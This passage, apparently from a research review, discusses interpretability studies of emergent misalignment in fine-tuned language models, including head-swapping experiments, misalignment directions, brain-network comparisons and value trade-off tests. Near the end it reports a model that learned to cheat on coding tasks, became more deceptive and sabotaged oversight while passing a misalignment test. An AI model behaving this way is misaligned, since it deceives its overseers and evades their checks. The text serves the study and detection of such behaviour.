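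Nadaf tested whether such directions are necessary for misalignment to develop. Blocking the directions for reckless speakers throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding activity along the reckless directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent, and a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The random controls matter because any large enough disturbance can change behaviour. However, blocking the reckless directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, which may be why misalignment did not develop.

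### Does the same change work in a second system?

If two systems use the same concept in the same way, an intervention that works in one should work in the other. Haseeb and Tahir tested this on three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads by how far the fine-tuned head's output pushed the original model's activity towards a direction associated with misaligned answers.

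Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, all three lists would have a head in common less than once in a thousand tries. Random draws are a weak baseline, though, because some heads may strongly influence later layers regardless of the training data.

The better evidence comes from replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column shows the average result for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

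| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The effect was large for finance and sports. For the medical copy, random replacement alone produced about a third of the drop.

The researchers then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy, the donor, into another. They measured S, how much more probable a fixed misaligned reply was than an aligned one (on a logarithmic scale), and computed

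$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

In the finance copy, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical copy's. The medical heads therefore restored a little over half of the effect. Across the six possible swaps, mean recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, where 1 means that the donor's heads produce as much of the effect as the copy's own.

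This comes closer to showing a shared mechanism than a similarity score does, because the researchers swapped parts between the models and measured the effects. But they used only nine prompts, and they measured the models' preferences between prepared replies, not what the models would write. All three copies also started from the same model, so they had the same heads in the same places before fine-tuning. Swapping parts between models with different origins would require translating between their activity, which could bring back the problems with stitching.

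Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, combined interventions of this kind with a similarity measure. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and measured the cosine between directions. The cosine averaged 0.77 between the medical and financial versions but was −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code versions. They then removed the insecure-code direction from the medical version's activity, which should have reduced misalignment if the two versions shared a single mechanism. Misalignment increased significantly instead, though removing the medical version's own direction did reduce it.

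The similarity and intervention results therefore agreed, but for only one pair of models. The similarity measure was also far more targeted than CKA because it compared only directions associated with misaligned behaviour. Part of the difference may come from format. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same bad medical advice as computer code lowered the cosine to 0.46. An average difference between aligned and misaligned replies can also reflect content and style, as Haseeb and Tahir point out about their own directions.

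Li and colleagues conclude that no general misalignment direction works across all such models. This appears to conflict with the OpenAI results, in which one feature helped control every misaligned model. But those models differed in their other features, the insecure-code model most of all. Both studies are consistent with misaligned models sharing some parts, with the number depending on the training data.

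### Interventions between networks and brains

Researchers can't freely swap parts between a network and a brain. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari discuss the only two studies they knew of that used an intervention to compare the two.

In the first, from 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used regression to link a network to recording sites in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. They used the network to design images that would drive a chosen site beyond its normal maximum, or activate one site while keeping the others quiet. The images had the intended effects, so the network's predictions held for images quite unlike the ones it had learned from.

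Grujičić and Illari count the work of Bashivan and colleagues as progress in prediction and control, but not yet as an explanation of how the brain recognizes objects. Activity above a neuron's normal range may not show what the neuron does in ordinary vision. Bashivan's team also did not trace how the altered activity affected later brain areas or the animal's behaviour.

The second study, by Sexton and Love in 2022, worked in the opposite direction. They used a linear map to translate brain activity into the format of a network layer, replaced the layer's own activity with the result, and checked whether the network still named the object correctly. Unlike regression alone, this tests whether the brain activity contains information that the network can use. All the areas they tested along the ventral stream, including early ones, matched the network's late layers best. They concluded that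 early areas carry information about object categories, probably because later areas send signals back.

The two studies differ on which brain areas correspond to which network layers. Bashivan and colleagues matched V4 to an intermediate layer, in line with the usual view that early areas match early layers. Sexton and Love found no such order. Grujičić and Illari argue that the two mappings can't both be right if the goal is to find the mechanism of object recognition.

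The stitching experiments suggest a possible reason. Brain activity that carries little more than an object's category could be enough to drive a late layer, but an early layer needs much more detail, which noisy brain recordings may not provide. A brain area could therefore match a late layer best even if most of its processing resembles that of an early layer.

### Choices on unfamiliar trade-offs

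A test of values needs choices in which gaining more of one thing means getting less of another. Suppose a system can take a harmless option with a gain of 2 or a harmful one with a larger gain, g. The cautious agent from the earlier example subtracts 5 for harm, so it takes the harmful option only when g is above 7. A more permissive agent that subtracts 2 takes it when g is above 4. If g never exceeds 3 in familiar situations, both agents always refuse the harmful option there, and an observer cannot tell them apart however many of these choices they see.

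Bayes' rule explains why agreement here is such weak evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{choice})}{P(\text{permissive}\mid\text{choice})}=\frac{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{cautious})}{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{permissive})}\times\frac{P(\text{cautious})}{P(\text{permissive})}$$

If both agents would certainly refuse, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If the agents choose exactly according to their valuations, a single choice at g = 5 settles the question. Raising g until a system switches also measures how much gain it requires before it accepts the harm. Two systems share values, in the sense of ranking options alike, only if they switch at the same points on every trade-off that matters.

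This test uses the same principle as controversial stimuli, but compares rival values instead of rival classifiers. It can also test only the rivals someone has thought of, such as an agent that cares about complaints rather than harm.

The misalignment studies show how easily a fixed set of questions can miss a problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored zero on their main misalignment test of 44 questions, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active after this training. In another experiment, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. An internal measurement can therefore give a reason to test further when the behaviour looks fine. The measurement was useful here partly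 because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and because brief fine-tuning had left most of the model's representations unchanged.

Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues measured how far its activity for each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but this somewhat overstates the relationship because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could explain part of the effect. Even so, a test whose questions are all far from the training data could make a misaligned model look safe.

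A system's choices also don't show why it made them. It may refuse a harmful option because it gives weight to harm, or because the option resembles something it learned to refuse. Combining the two kinds of test could help separate these explanations. A researcher could weaken the system's representation of harm, keep the description of the options the same, and measure whether the switching point moves. If it doesn't, harm probably wasn't the reason for the refusal, unless the system also represents harm somewhere else.
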